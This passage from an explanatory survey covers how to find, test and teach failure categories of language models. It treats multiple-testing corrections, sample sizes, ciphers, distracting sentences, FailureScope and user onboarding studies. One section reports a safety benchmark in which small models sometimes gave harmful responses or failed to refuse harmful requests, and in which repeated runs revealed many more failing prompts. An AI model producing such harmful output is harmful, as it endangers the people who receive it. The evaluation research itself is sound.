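Without a correction, three categories pass the usual cutoff of 0.05. The *Bonferroni correction* keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5% by dividing the cutoff by the number of tests. Each category then needs a p-value of 0.01 or less, and only the time zones category passes.

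The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* controls the false discovery rate instead, which allows a few false alarms in a longer list of findings. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/5, the next with 0.05 × 2/5, and so on. It accepts every category down to the last one that meets its cutoff, so time zones and unit conversion pass here. It seems reasonable for a list of warnings, but Bonferroni is safer if acting on one false alarm would be expensive.

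The number of tests must include every category tried on the fresh inputs, even those that failed. It doesn't need to include the groups an algorithm searched in the discovery set, because chance patterns in that set don't carry over to new inputs. Without fresh inputs, the analyst would also have to count those groups and every idea a reader considered and rejected.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee can fail when the tests depend on each other in certain ways, and failure categories often overlap. Madras and colleagues use a variant, e-BH, that works under any dependence. It replaces p-values with *e-values*, scores that average at most 1 if there is no real pattern. An e-value resembles the money left from a one-dollar bet against chance, so a large value is strong evidence. With K hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of α, e-BH accepts the k highest scores, using the largest k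 for which:

k-th highest score ≥ K ÷ (α × k)

With 20 categories and a target of 10%, a category needs a score of 200 if it is the only strong one, but only 20 if ten are strong. DISCO lowers the required score by setting K to the number of hypotheses it tested, whereas ordinary e-BH needs K to be chosen in advance.

### How many fresh members are enough?

About 30 fresh members are enough to tell a category with a true error rate of 40% from an average of 20%. This assumes a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning that a real weakness of this size would pass the test 80% of the time. With p₀ as the average and p₁ as the category's rate, the normal approximation gives:

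n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀))²

For 20% and 40%, n is 28.6, which rounds up to 29. This approximation is slightly too low. An exact calculation gives 35 members, and the category passes if the model gets at least 12 of them wrong.

The formula treats the 20% as known. If the analyst has to measure it on a comparison set of the same size, each set must be about twice the size the formula gives.

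| Category's true error rate | Members needed if the 20% is known | Members needed with an equal comparison set |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 18 |
| 40% | 29 | 64 |
| 30% | 109 | 231 |
| 25% | 419 | 862 |

Testing a large weakness therefore takes few questions, and there is little excuse for publishing a category like "leap-day intervals" without a test. A small weakness can take 400 questions to test, and few benchmarks contain that many of one narrow kind. Testing more categories also raises the number needed. With a Bonferroni correction for ten categories, the 29 members in the table become 53.

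These sizes are for deciding whether a weakness exists. Even with 30 members, the estimated error rate would be imprecise, since 12 errors out of 30 are compatible with rates from about 25% to 58%.

### Letting a language model find the members

If a category makes up 5% of incoming questions, finding 30 members means checking about 600 questions. A program can check for leap days, but many categories depend on meaning. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, a search for the word "location" found only 6% of the hotel reviews about location, and a search for a longer list of words and phrases found 65%.

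The paper's tool, SemSlicer, uses a language model to label the texts instead. The user names a property, and the tool turns it into a yes-or-no question with a few labeled examples. A small model then answers the question for every text. Labeling 6,000 online comments this way cost up to $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 groups whose members were already labeled. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of texts labeled as members that really belong) with recall (the share of real members that the tool finds). F1 averaged 71.6% for the best automatic version and 75.9% when a person helped write the questions. The tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. Some of the apparent mistakes were gaps in the reference labels. When the researchers checked 40 texts that SemSlicer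 seemed to have included wrongly, they judged that 24 did belong.

SemSlicer's labels were accurate enough to find weak groups. Under the reference labels, the tested models did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 groups. All seven also showed up as weak under SemSlicer's labels, along with one false alarm.

Wrongly included cases dilute the measured error rate, as they did for the careless rater of leap-day questions:

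measured rate = precision × members' error rate + (1 − precision) × non-members' error rate

If the true error rates are 60% for members and 20% for non-members, and precision is 80%, the measured rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. To correct for this, an analyst can estimate the precision by checking a random sample of the labeled members by hand, then solve the formula for the members' error rate.

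Precision is hardest to maintain for rare categories. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions belong to a category, and a labeler recognizes 90% of members but also wrongly includes 5% of non-members. It labels 45 members and about 48 non-members as belonging, so its precision is just under 50%, although it labels about 95% of all questions correctly.

A labeler can miss some members without harm if it misses them at random, but it may find only the obvious ones. A labeler that recognizes leap-day questions only when they mention 29 February could return the easiest members, because their wording gives the target model the date it might otherwise leave out. Using the target model as the labeler is risky for the same reason. If it misses a leap day in an interval, it may both leave the question out of the category and answer it wrongly. To check for this, a different model or a person should label a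 sample of the rejected questions.

Where people do the labeling, the active slice discovery that Zhang and colleagues tested can reduce how much they have to read.

### Failures that a single run misses

Most error lists come from asking each question once, but a language model's answers can vary between runs. If a model has a 10% chance of failing a question, it has a 90% chance of answering correctly in a single run and a 59% chance of answering correctly in five runs in a row. Some of the questions marked correct in a discovery set are therefore ones the model sometimes gets wrong.

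Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how many failures a short test misses. They ran each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, five times on two small models, and then 150 times in a separate run. A response counted as a failure if it was harmful or didn't properly refuse a harmful request.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
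|---|---|---|
| Failed responses, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failed responses, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

The share of failed responses barely changed, while the number of prompts with a failure doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. An analyst who wants a category's average error rate can therefore ask each question once and use the remaining runs for more questions. Asking 100 questions once each gives a more certain estimate than asking ten questions ten times each, because repeated answers to the same question tend to be alike. Repeated runs are worthwhile when even a rare failure matters, as with harmful advice.

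Repeated runs also give the judge model more chances to make a mistake. It agreed with a human grader on 80% of 200 responses (kappa = 0.598). If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, and these mistakes were spread evenly, 14% of perfectly safe prompts would show a failure within 150 runs. Of the prompts with no failure in five runs, 16.0% failed in the longer test for Qwen and 3.8% for Gemma. Gemma's figure is too low for the judge to have wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of its safe responses, but some of Qwen's hidden failures may be the judge's mistakes.

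The hidden failures were partly predictable. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the prompts' text and the results of the five runs, then ranked the prompts that had not yet failed. They excluded from the training data any prompts with the same intent as the ones being ranked. The top 10% of the ranking contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's. For Qwen, a much simpler ranking by similarity to prompts that had already failed did almost as well, finding hidden failures at 2.4 times the rate of random choice.

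Failures therefore tend to occur on similar inputs, as any useful failure category requires, though most of the hidden failures ranked outside the top 10%. The ranking used similarity rather than named categories, but it suggests which inputs to rerun first when the number of runs is limited. Once a category has passed a test on fresh inputs, the analyst should start by rerunning the members that the model initially answered correctly.

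## When does a category carry over to other datasets and models?

A test on fresh inputs can show that a category predicts failures for one model on questions from one source. People usually want to use the category on other questions, on another company's model, or on the next version of the same model, and it can stop predicting failures for a different reason in each case.

On a new dataset, the model has the same weaknesses, but features that occurred together in the old questions may not occur together in the new ones. The weak skills identified with EvalTree carried over fairly well between two mathematics benchmarks. A different model may not have the weakness at all. A new version of the same model may share many of its predecessor's weaknesses, but its developer has probably tried to fix the errors that people complained about.

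### Telling a cause from a correlate

Suppose the 50 leap-day questions are also the longest in the benchmark, because their writer added a sentence of background to each. New questions from the same source wouldn't show whether leap days or length causes the errors. But if payroll staff ask the model short questions about leap days, only the category based on the cause will predict whether the model gets them wrong.

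An analyst can look for the cause with pairs of questions that differ in one feature. For example, "How many days are there from 20 February to 10 March 2024?" (answer 19) pairs with the same question about 2023 (answer 18), which has the same length and wording apart from the year. Suppose the model answers 100 such pairs as follows.

| | Ordinary year right | Ordinary year wrong |
|---|---|---|
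| Leap year right | 61 | 4 |
| Leap year wrong | 27 | 8 |

Only the 31 pairs with one right and one wrong answer help show whether the leap day makes a difference. If it made none, the leap-year version would be the wrong one in about half of them. It is the wrong one in 27, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

To test length as well, the analyst can write every question with and without the background sentence. The pattern of error rates then depends on the cause.

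| Cause of the errors | Short, ordinary year | Long, ordinary year | Short, leap year | Long, leap year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap day | 12% | 12% | 35% | 35% |
| Length | 12% | 35% | 12% | 35% |
| Leap day in a long question | 12% | 12% | 12% | 35% |

Without the short leap-year questions, nobody could tell these three explanations apart.

Changing one feature often changes another, though. Swapping the year also changes the answer from 19 to 18, and a model may find some numbers easier to produce than others. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 but only 17% when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The analyst should therefore vary the dates so that both halves of the pairs have a similar spread of answers. Similarly, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*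 (2026) studied how word frequency affects copying, but rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalized, so it used only lowercase words and matched the lengths of common and rare ones.

Even a proven cause of errors may apply to only one model. It should carry over to other models if it comes from something they share, such as how companies train them.

### Embers of Autoregression

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of existing text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used this fact to derive failure categories before collecting any errors. One of their predictions was that models would do worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text, even on tasks with only one possible answer. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

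P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well an output fits the input, and the second is how common that output is in general. Suppose a coded message says "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" The model's reading of the code favors "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times more likely at the end of such a sentence. The combined odds are then 50 to 1 for "own". GPT-4 did give "own" for this sentence. A model that read the code perfectly would rule out "own" no matter how common it is, so the effect of how common an output is should shrink as models get better at a task.

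The main experiment used the rot-13 cipher, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, made a less probable set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and made an even less probable set by shuffling the words of those sentences. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the original sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones. The coded texts were about equally improbable in all three sets, so the difference in accuracy came from the probability of the answers, not the inputs.

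In another test, the researchers changed one word in each sentence, as in the owl example. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more plausible sentence more often than the right one. So the theory had predicted what the wrong answers would be, as well as which inputs would cause them.

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally difficult common ones. The most common shift ciphers in web text use shifts of 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Difficulty is very unlikely to explain the gap, because a shift of 2 lies between shifts of 1 and 3.

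The theory was also tested on sorting, where it correctly predicted a gap between the two orders for words and almost none for numbers. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. Ascending and descending order are about equally common for numbers, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%.

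The prediction carried over to models from other companies. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and again found that probability affected accuracy.

However, the theory predicts only which of two inputs is harder, so someone still has to measure the error rate for each model. McCoy and colleagues warned that their figures might not hold even for other versions of the same model. For example, they noticed that GPT-4 reversed lists of words much better in its chat interface than through the programming interface they had used.

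The input determines the correct answer, so membership in the category doesn't depend on the model's output. The category is still awkward to apply, because nobody can tell how probable a decoded message is without decoding it. A user can estimate the probability from the kind of text, since passwords and serial numbers are less predictable than ordinary prose. Rare tasks are easier to recognize because the instructions usually name the task.

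### What happened in newer models

OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, had extra training to work through problems in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

| Test | GPT-4, June 2023 version | o1, September 2024 preview |
|---|---|---|
| Rot-13, most probable answers | 51% | 92% |
| Rot-13, least probable answers | 13% | 47% |
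| Acronyms from first letters (common) | 76% | 100% |
| Acronyms from second letters (rare) | 3% | 99.9% |

o1 did not share GPT-4's weakness on rare acronyms, but it was still less accurate when the answer was improbable. The accuracy gap between probable and improbable answers grew from 38 points for GPT-4 to 45 points for o1. GPT-4 failed 1.8 times as often on improbable answers as on probable ones, and o1 failed 6.6 times as often.

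Scores near 100% can hide a remaining weakness, so the researchers tested o1 on harder versions of two tasks. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 sorted them more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It handled cipher shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answers were probable, but did better on the more common shift of 13 when they were improbable. It also wrote far more hidden reasoning for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although it got nearly all of both right.

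Evidence on later models is less direct. In *CipherBank* (2025), wrong decodings by o1 and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, often closely resembled the original text. A bias toward plausible words would produce this, but so would a few careless mistakes with letters. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which studies automatically written prompts, found that better prompts helped most on uncommon shifts, and suggests that these prompts help the model wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other. That may be how the prompts help, but difficulty with wrapping around can't explain GPT-4's original results. GPT-4 did far better with a shift of 13, which wraps around for half the letters, than with a shift of 2, which does so for only two.

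Some 2026 models still do much better on common tasks than on rare ones. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models 80 programming problems in ordinary languages and in five esoteric ones, which are designed to be strange. The best models solved every problem in Python, but the highest score in any esoteric language was GPT-5.4's 11.2%, even with documentation and feedback from running the code.

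The five esoteric languages are hard by design as well as rare. Python has at least 340 times as many public code repositories as any of them. Brainfuck has about 24 times as many repositories as Befunge-98, but the best score was lower in Brainfuck (6.2%) than in Befunge-98 (11.2%). A closer comparison would use an invented language that is as easy as Python, perhaps Python with different keywords.

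Training experiments provide better evidence that rarity is a cause. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) planted unusual tasks in training data at chosen frequencies, then trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The larger models learned rare tasks that the smaller ones didn't. So rarity does cause failures, but how rare a task must be before a model fails at it depends on the model's size. A larger model may succeed at most of the rare tasks that a small model fails.

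### One irrelevant sentence

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned existing school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, then added a sentence that doesn't affect the answer. Suppose a library buys 40 books in May and 25 in June, and six of the June books have torn covers. The library has still bought 65 books, but a model may subtract the six and answer 59. Adding such a sentence lowered accuracy by up to 65% in the original tests, and the paper concluded that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

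One objection is that the extra sentence also makes the problem longer and usually adds a number. The original problems with irrelevant sentences aren't public, so Qu and Gomes (2026) wrote their own for *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. They also wrote neutral sentences of matching length, with and without the same numbers. In the library example, a neutral sentence might mention that the building is at 6 Mill Road. The table shows how much each addition lowered accuracy, in percentage points, when the models reasoned step by step.

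| Added sentence | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no number | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Neutral, same number | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Distracting | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |

Length alone had almost no effect, and a stray number had a modest effect. Most of the drop came from what the distracting sentence seemed to imply. This pattern held for models from three companies, which is good evidence that the category reflects a cause of the errors. Llama's score fell more with a distracting sentence than with a sentence that actually required another calculation step, which lowered it by 3.8 points.

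The conclusion that models only match patterns is harder to defend. Qu and Gomes found that Llama first plans the operations and later fills in the numbers, and that the distracting sentence corrupts the plan. When they doubled the output of 134 attention heads, components that move information between words, the model solved 51% of the problems it had failed, compared with 19% when they doubled a similar number of random heads elsewhere. The same treatment had a smaller advantage over random heads in Gemma and Qwen, so the weakness carried over to those models better than the repair did. The category "uses a number that has no bearing on the question" is also more useful for predicting errors than "doesn't reason", because the model solves 95% of the plain problems.

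The size of the drop also depends on which distracting sentences are used. A language model proposed three for each template, and the researchers picked one plausible enough to distract. Ordinary users may rarely include such sentences, or may include more distracting ones.

All three models date from 2024. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) has some evidence on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, from a different task. The models had to judge whether medical cases contained enough information for a decision. Without reasoning, adding irrelevant text led to more errors on cases that had enough information and fewer on cases that didn't. These effects were generally smaller with reasoning. Irrelevant text therefore still affects newer models, but it can also push them toward the right answer, so "irrelevant text causes errors" is too simple a description.

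### Grouping questions by which models fail them

An analyst can look for questions that the same models get wrong instead of explaining why models fail. *FailureScope* does this with 2,664 questions from six benchmarks and 18 models. It keeps the 1,253 questions that at least one of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku got wrong. It then clusters these questions into 25 groups, based mainly on the 18 models' results on each question and slightly on its text.

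To test whether the groups carry over to a new model, the method leaves out one model, rebuilds the groups from the other 17 and predicts which groups the missing model will mostly fail. The measure is *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen group the model mostly fails has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen group it doesn't. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Suppose the model mostly fails groups with predicted risks of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, but not groups with risks of 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

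Predicting failure wherever most other models fail gave an AUC of 0.74. Copying the results of the most similar model gave 0.88. The difference suggests that models have distinct weaknesses and that similar models share them.

#### Weak models or bad grading?

The data have a serious problem, however. All four filtering models failed 836 of the 1,253 questions, and 809 of these came from two benchmarks, MMLU and MBPP (a set of short Python tasks). At least one filtering model failed 91% of the MMLU questions and 98% of the MBPP ones.

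Some of these failures are hard to believe. The filtering models failed 93% to 100% of a group of questions on business governance, while Llama-3 70B, an older open model, failed 7%, and even the much smaller Llama-2 7B failed only 52%. FailureScope's own software graded the filtering models and two others, but the results for the 12 open models came from an archived public leaderboard. The most likely explanation is that the software wrongly rejected many correct answers, although some of the questions may also be defective.

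Faulty grading would make the prediction look better than it is. If one program rejects the same answers from six models, each model's results will closely predict the others'. A closely related method that averages five similar models had an AUC between 0.947 and 1.000 for these six, compared with 0.84 across all models and 0.51 for the open model Yi-34B. The pseudocode also passes the full table of results to the prediction step, including those of the model being predicted, and doesn't show which results that step may use to measure similarity. A fairer test would regrade the answers and start with the 417 questions on which the filtering models disagreed.

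#### How distinct are the groups?

The silhouette score is 0.119 on a scale from −1 to 1, so many questions are nearly as close to another group as to their own. When the researcher shuffled each model's results but kept the groups the same, the score fell to −0.085 on average. But groups fitted to one table will usually fit it better than a shuffled copy, even if the table contains only noise. Re-clustering each shuffled table would be a stronger test.

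The table was also missing 55.2% of its values, because the leaderboard covered only three of the benchmarks. FailureScope filled each gap with the model's average. Filling the gaps with zeros would have produced 10 groups instead of 25.

The groups' names also fit poorly. In a check on an earlier version with 15 groups, a second language model judged that only 54.7% of sampled questions matched their group's name. For groups about arithmetic, 93.3% matched, so some names may be good enough to use as categories, but a person couldn't rely on most of them to sort new questions.

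#### Choosing questions for a new model

FailureScope also uses the groups to choose a short test for a new model, in order to rank the groups from weakest to strongest. It measures success with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the ranking matches the ranking from the full results and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

| How the questions were chosen | 25 questions | 50 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
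|---|---|---|---|---|
| By group | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Evenly from each benchmark | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| At random | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The groups gave a clear advantage at 50 questions, but an even draw from each benchmark did as well at 100, so someone who can run 100 questions doesn't need the groups for this purpose. The fall from 0.81 to 0.74 with twice as many questions is probably noise, which also makes the lead at 50 less certain.

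#### Long conversations

The same method found six groups among 363 conversations with five newer models. The largest group had 162 conversations, mostly with six earlier exchanges, and all five models failed every one. Earlier exchanges are easy to count before the model answers, so their number could define a category based on the input. But conversations with more exchanges also contain more text and instructions, so the number of exchanges may correlate with failure without causing it. Testing models on the same text and instructions, divided into two exchanges in one version and six in the other, would help show which matters.

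These groups' silhouette score of 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds because five pass-or-fail results can form only 32 patterns. Many conversations will therefore have identical results and fall into tight groups. Another group consists of 21 conversations that only GPT-5.4 failed, and FailureScope describes this as a suspected fault in the testing software.

### How fast do categories lapse?

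Some categories become useless within one or two generations of models. One version of GPT-4 got 3% of second-letter acronyms right, and a version of o1 from 15 months later got 99.9%. Most of the warnings about GPT-3.5-turbo's school mathematics no longer applied to GPT-4o.

A category can stop applying to the same model when its reasoning setting changes. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six models, which made 590 errors in 3,000 attempts with reasoning switched off and 20 with reasoning set to high. A warning that a model miscounts letters should therefore state the reasoning setting as well as the model version.

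FailureScope shows that an old list of failure categories could be badly misleading for a newer model. Llama-2 7B failed every question in a group of word problems about people's ages, while GPT-5.4 failed none. The paper does not claim that groups built from small open models would apply to much stronger ones, because each held-out model was about as capable as some of the others.

Categories based on simple procedures seem to stop predicting failures soonest, probably because a model that reasons in steps can carry out these procedures one letter or number at a time. The tendency to fail when the correct answer is improbable lasted longer, at least through o1. This pattern is tentative because most of the evidence compares only two models or two settings. No study seems to follow a fixed list of categories through a long series of releases, so nobody can say how long a typical category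 lasts.

Anyone who relies on a category should repeat the test on fresh inputs at each model release. If the model answers all of 50 leap-day questions correctly, its error rate on such questions is probably below about 7%. The analyst should then try harder questions from the category, such as ones about intervals that span several leap years. A weakness may appear only on hard inputs, as o1's weakness at reverse sorting appeared only on difficult lists.

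## Do named categories help people and programs foresee failures?

A reliable failure category can prevent mistakes only if a person or program uses it. A person can keep it in mind when deciding whether to trust a model, and a program can apply it to each question and pass the risky ones to someone else. But people already have hunches about what a model can do, and a program can estimate the chance of failure without naming any category.

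### What people assume from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked survey participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its response to a different question and let them revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgments on 79 tasks from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen to be difficult for language models.

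For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they seemed to go by subject and apparent difficulty, as they might with a person. They were also more likely to change it after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average chances of 46% and 32% as estimated by a small model trained on the responses.

Language models often violate these expectations. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which position a soccer player ended up in, then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. Seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would get the second puzzle right.

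A more capable model can give more wrong answers in use if people trust it with tasks it can't do. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits will use it only for arithmetic and always get right answers. If the same user trusts the second model with all three subjects and uses it equally for each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

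To compare eight real models, the researchers scored how well people's expected confidence matched each model's results:

score for one question = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is people's confidence in it, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. The researchers rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, with equal weights but the worst, 0.379, with α set to 99. That setting fits a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure it is right.

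The best score at that setting was only 0.392, so the reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. At such a high weight, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and a best score of 0.392 implies that people would be a little over 60% confident on those questions for all eight models. The confidence figures also came from the small model imitating the survey participants, rather than from people who had used GPT-4. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people overlook failures in general than that they overlook GPT-4's failures in particular.

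### Teaching people where a model fails

Warnings about specific weaknesses might correct these hunches. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with IntegrAI, a system that finds patterns automatically and turns them into lessons.

1. *Find regions.* An algorithm searches the embeddings for regions where people would do better if they relied on the model more, or less, than they do.
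2. *Describe them.* A language model describes each region from examples inside and outside it, then rewrites the description after seeing counterexamples.
3. *Teach.* A participant answers a question from the region with the model's answer on screen and learns whether each of them was right. The participant then reads the description, with advice to use or ignore the model there. Lessons that the participant got wrong come up again at the end.

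In one task, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road photos with help from an object detector. In the other, they answered MMLU questions and could see GPT-3.5-turbo's answer with a one-sentence explanation. Some participants also received advice during the test whenever an example fell inside a region.

| | Accuracy, traffic lights | Accuracy, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
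| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with model | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with model, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with model, after lessons and with live advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with model, live advice only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons significantly improved accuracy on traffic lights (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests) but not on MMLU. Live advice without lessons may have lowered accuracy on MMLU, though that drop wasn't significant after correction (p = 0.10).

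In the traffic-light study, another group practiced on examples from regions found by Domino, without written descriptions, and reached 80.4%. This differed by 2.2 points from the result with the full lessons, which could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show how much the descriptions contributed.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the MMLU result. The model was far better than the people, and its explanations often included signs of doubt, such as a statement that a question lacked necessary information. Participants therefore already had some warning of errors. Even those without lessons had received a card describing the model and its performance, so the study compared people who had more information about the model with people who had less.

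Joint accuracy is also a poor measure of whether people learned anything. Someone who answers 52.8% of questions correctly without the model gains from ignoring it only where it is wrong more than 47.2% of the time, an error ratio of about 0.9. Suppose a category makes up 10% of the questions and the model gets half of those wrong. A person who learns the category perfectly and answers all of those questions without the model would gain 2.8 points on them, or 0.3 points overall. The study couldn't have detected a gain this small, because its uncertainty ranges from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 4.

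### Were the failure patterns there to teach?

Stringham and colleagues started from the MMLU result and checked the stages of the process separately. To test whether the model's errors were too scattered to form patterns worth teaching, they grouped questions by the datasets' existing labels, which were subject for MMLU and school skill for MathCAMPS.

The models' errors did form sizable patterns. On MathCAMPS, the same cutoff (an error ratio of 0.5) gave five weak skills for GPT-3.5-turbo, one for GPT-4o, four for Claude 3 Opus, and seven each for Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku. On MMLU's health questions, two subjects crossed the cutoff for GPT-3.5-turbo and accounted for 36.7% of its errors. Subjects in law, philosophy, physics and chemistry also crossed it, but none in history or biology did.

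Stringham and colleagues left out one MathCAMPS skill with an accuracy of 0% because it would have skewed the analysis. A skill that a model never gets right would be a clear warning of future failures, but a score of zero can also result from faulty grading, so the skill deserved a closer look.

### Did the automatic methods find them?

Stringham and colleagues next tested whether the patterns existed but the automatic descriptions missed them. They used the labels above the cutoff as an answer key and tried four methods. The simplest, Direct, gave GPT-4o all the errors and asked what they had in common. The others were IntegrAI; D5, which also uses the model's correct answers; and Mapper graphs, which join overlapping clusters of embeddings.

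A judge model rated how well each generated description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The recall score is the best rating for each known pattern, averaged across the patterns.

| Target model and dataset | Known patterns | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
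| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Direct beat IntegrAI in five of the seven cases, tied on GPT-4o and lost on Sonnet, where it came last. Mapper graphs came first on Sonnet and, narrowly, on MMLU mathematics. The judge's ratings agreed well with a person's (weighted kappa of 0.74 or 0.84, depending on how heavily large disagreements count), so they are fairly trustworthy.

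Most of the scores are still too low for teaching. Stringham and colleagues read the descriptions themselves and found that those rated 4 were usually detailed enough, while those rated 3 often left out something important. For virology, the best description any method produced was "requires understanding of biological or biochemical mechanisms", which earned a 3 and would also apply to many questions outside virology. Average recall reached 4 only on MMLU mathematics.

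Giving the methods the target model's written reasoning along with the questions didn't reliably help. It raised Direct's score from 2.86 to 3.48 for Sonnet but lowered it from 3.92 to 3.00 for Opus. In some cases where scores fell, the descriptions shifted toward general remarks about complexity or the number of steps.

Direct succeeded using only errors, but this doesn't show that comparing errors with right answers is unnecessary, because recall doesn't penalize false patterns. A method could name all five weak subjects and add "word problems", which fits the right answers just as well, without losing any points. The results show that a capable language model can often recognize a known weakness in a list of errors, but other patterns it names may not be weaknesses.

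The teaching plausibly failed because the descriptions were poor, since IntegrAI scored low on MMLU mathematics. Mozannar and colleagues' own tests also support this explanation. When they planted regions in simulated MMLU data, the regions IntegrAI found matched them with an adjusted Rand index of only 0.17.

### Asking people to predict failures

Stringham and colleagues then repeated the MMLU teaching with a different measure. Participants said whether they would use the model for each question, wouldn't use it, or were uncertain, and no longer had to answer the question themselves. This measures whether people know when the model is unreliable, separately from whether they can answer better than it does.

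Twenty people judged 20 questions, took lessons that used the descriptions from the earlier study, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen participants improved. The average gain was statistically significant (p = 0.0009) and large compared with the differences between people (Cohen's d = 0.88, where 0.8 is conventionally large). Participants without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, and the others gained 11.

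Teaching can therefore help people apply warnings, even when the descriptions are flawed. But the study had no untaught group, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same questions twice. The participants were NLP doctoral students and their friends, because crowdworkers in a pilot study often misunderstood the task or gave nonsensical reasons. The students and their friends were probably more attentive than typical users. The target model was GPT-3.5-turbo, and current models fail on far fewer MMLU questions.

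The scoring may also have exaggerated the gain. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, so the right answer was "uncertain". Nobody got these right before the lessons, when they had no descriptions to check against, but 63% of the judgments were right afterwards. If the overall score includes these questions, they alone would add about 16 points (63% of a quarter of the questions), close to the whole average gain. The paper's account of the test screen also suggests that answers counted as right if they followed from the lessons. In that case, the score measures how well people apply the descriptions, but not how often the model fails on the questions they flag.

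The results by subject are more informative. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, both of which the descriptions mentioned. It fell on four subjects that they didn't mention:

| Subject | Before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
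| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

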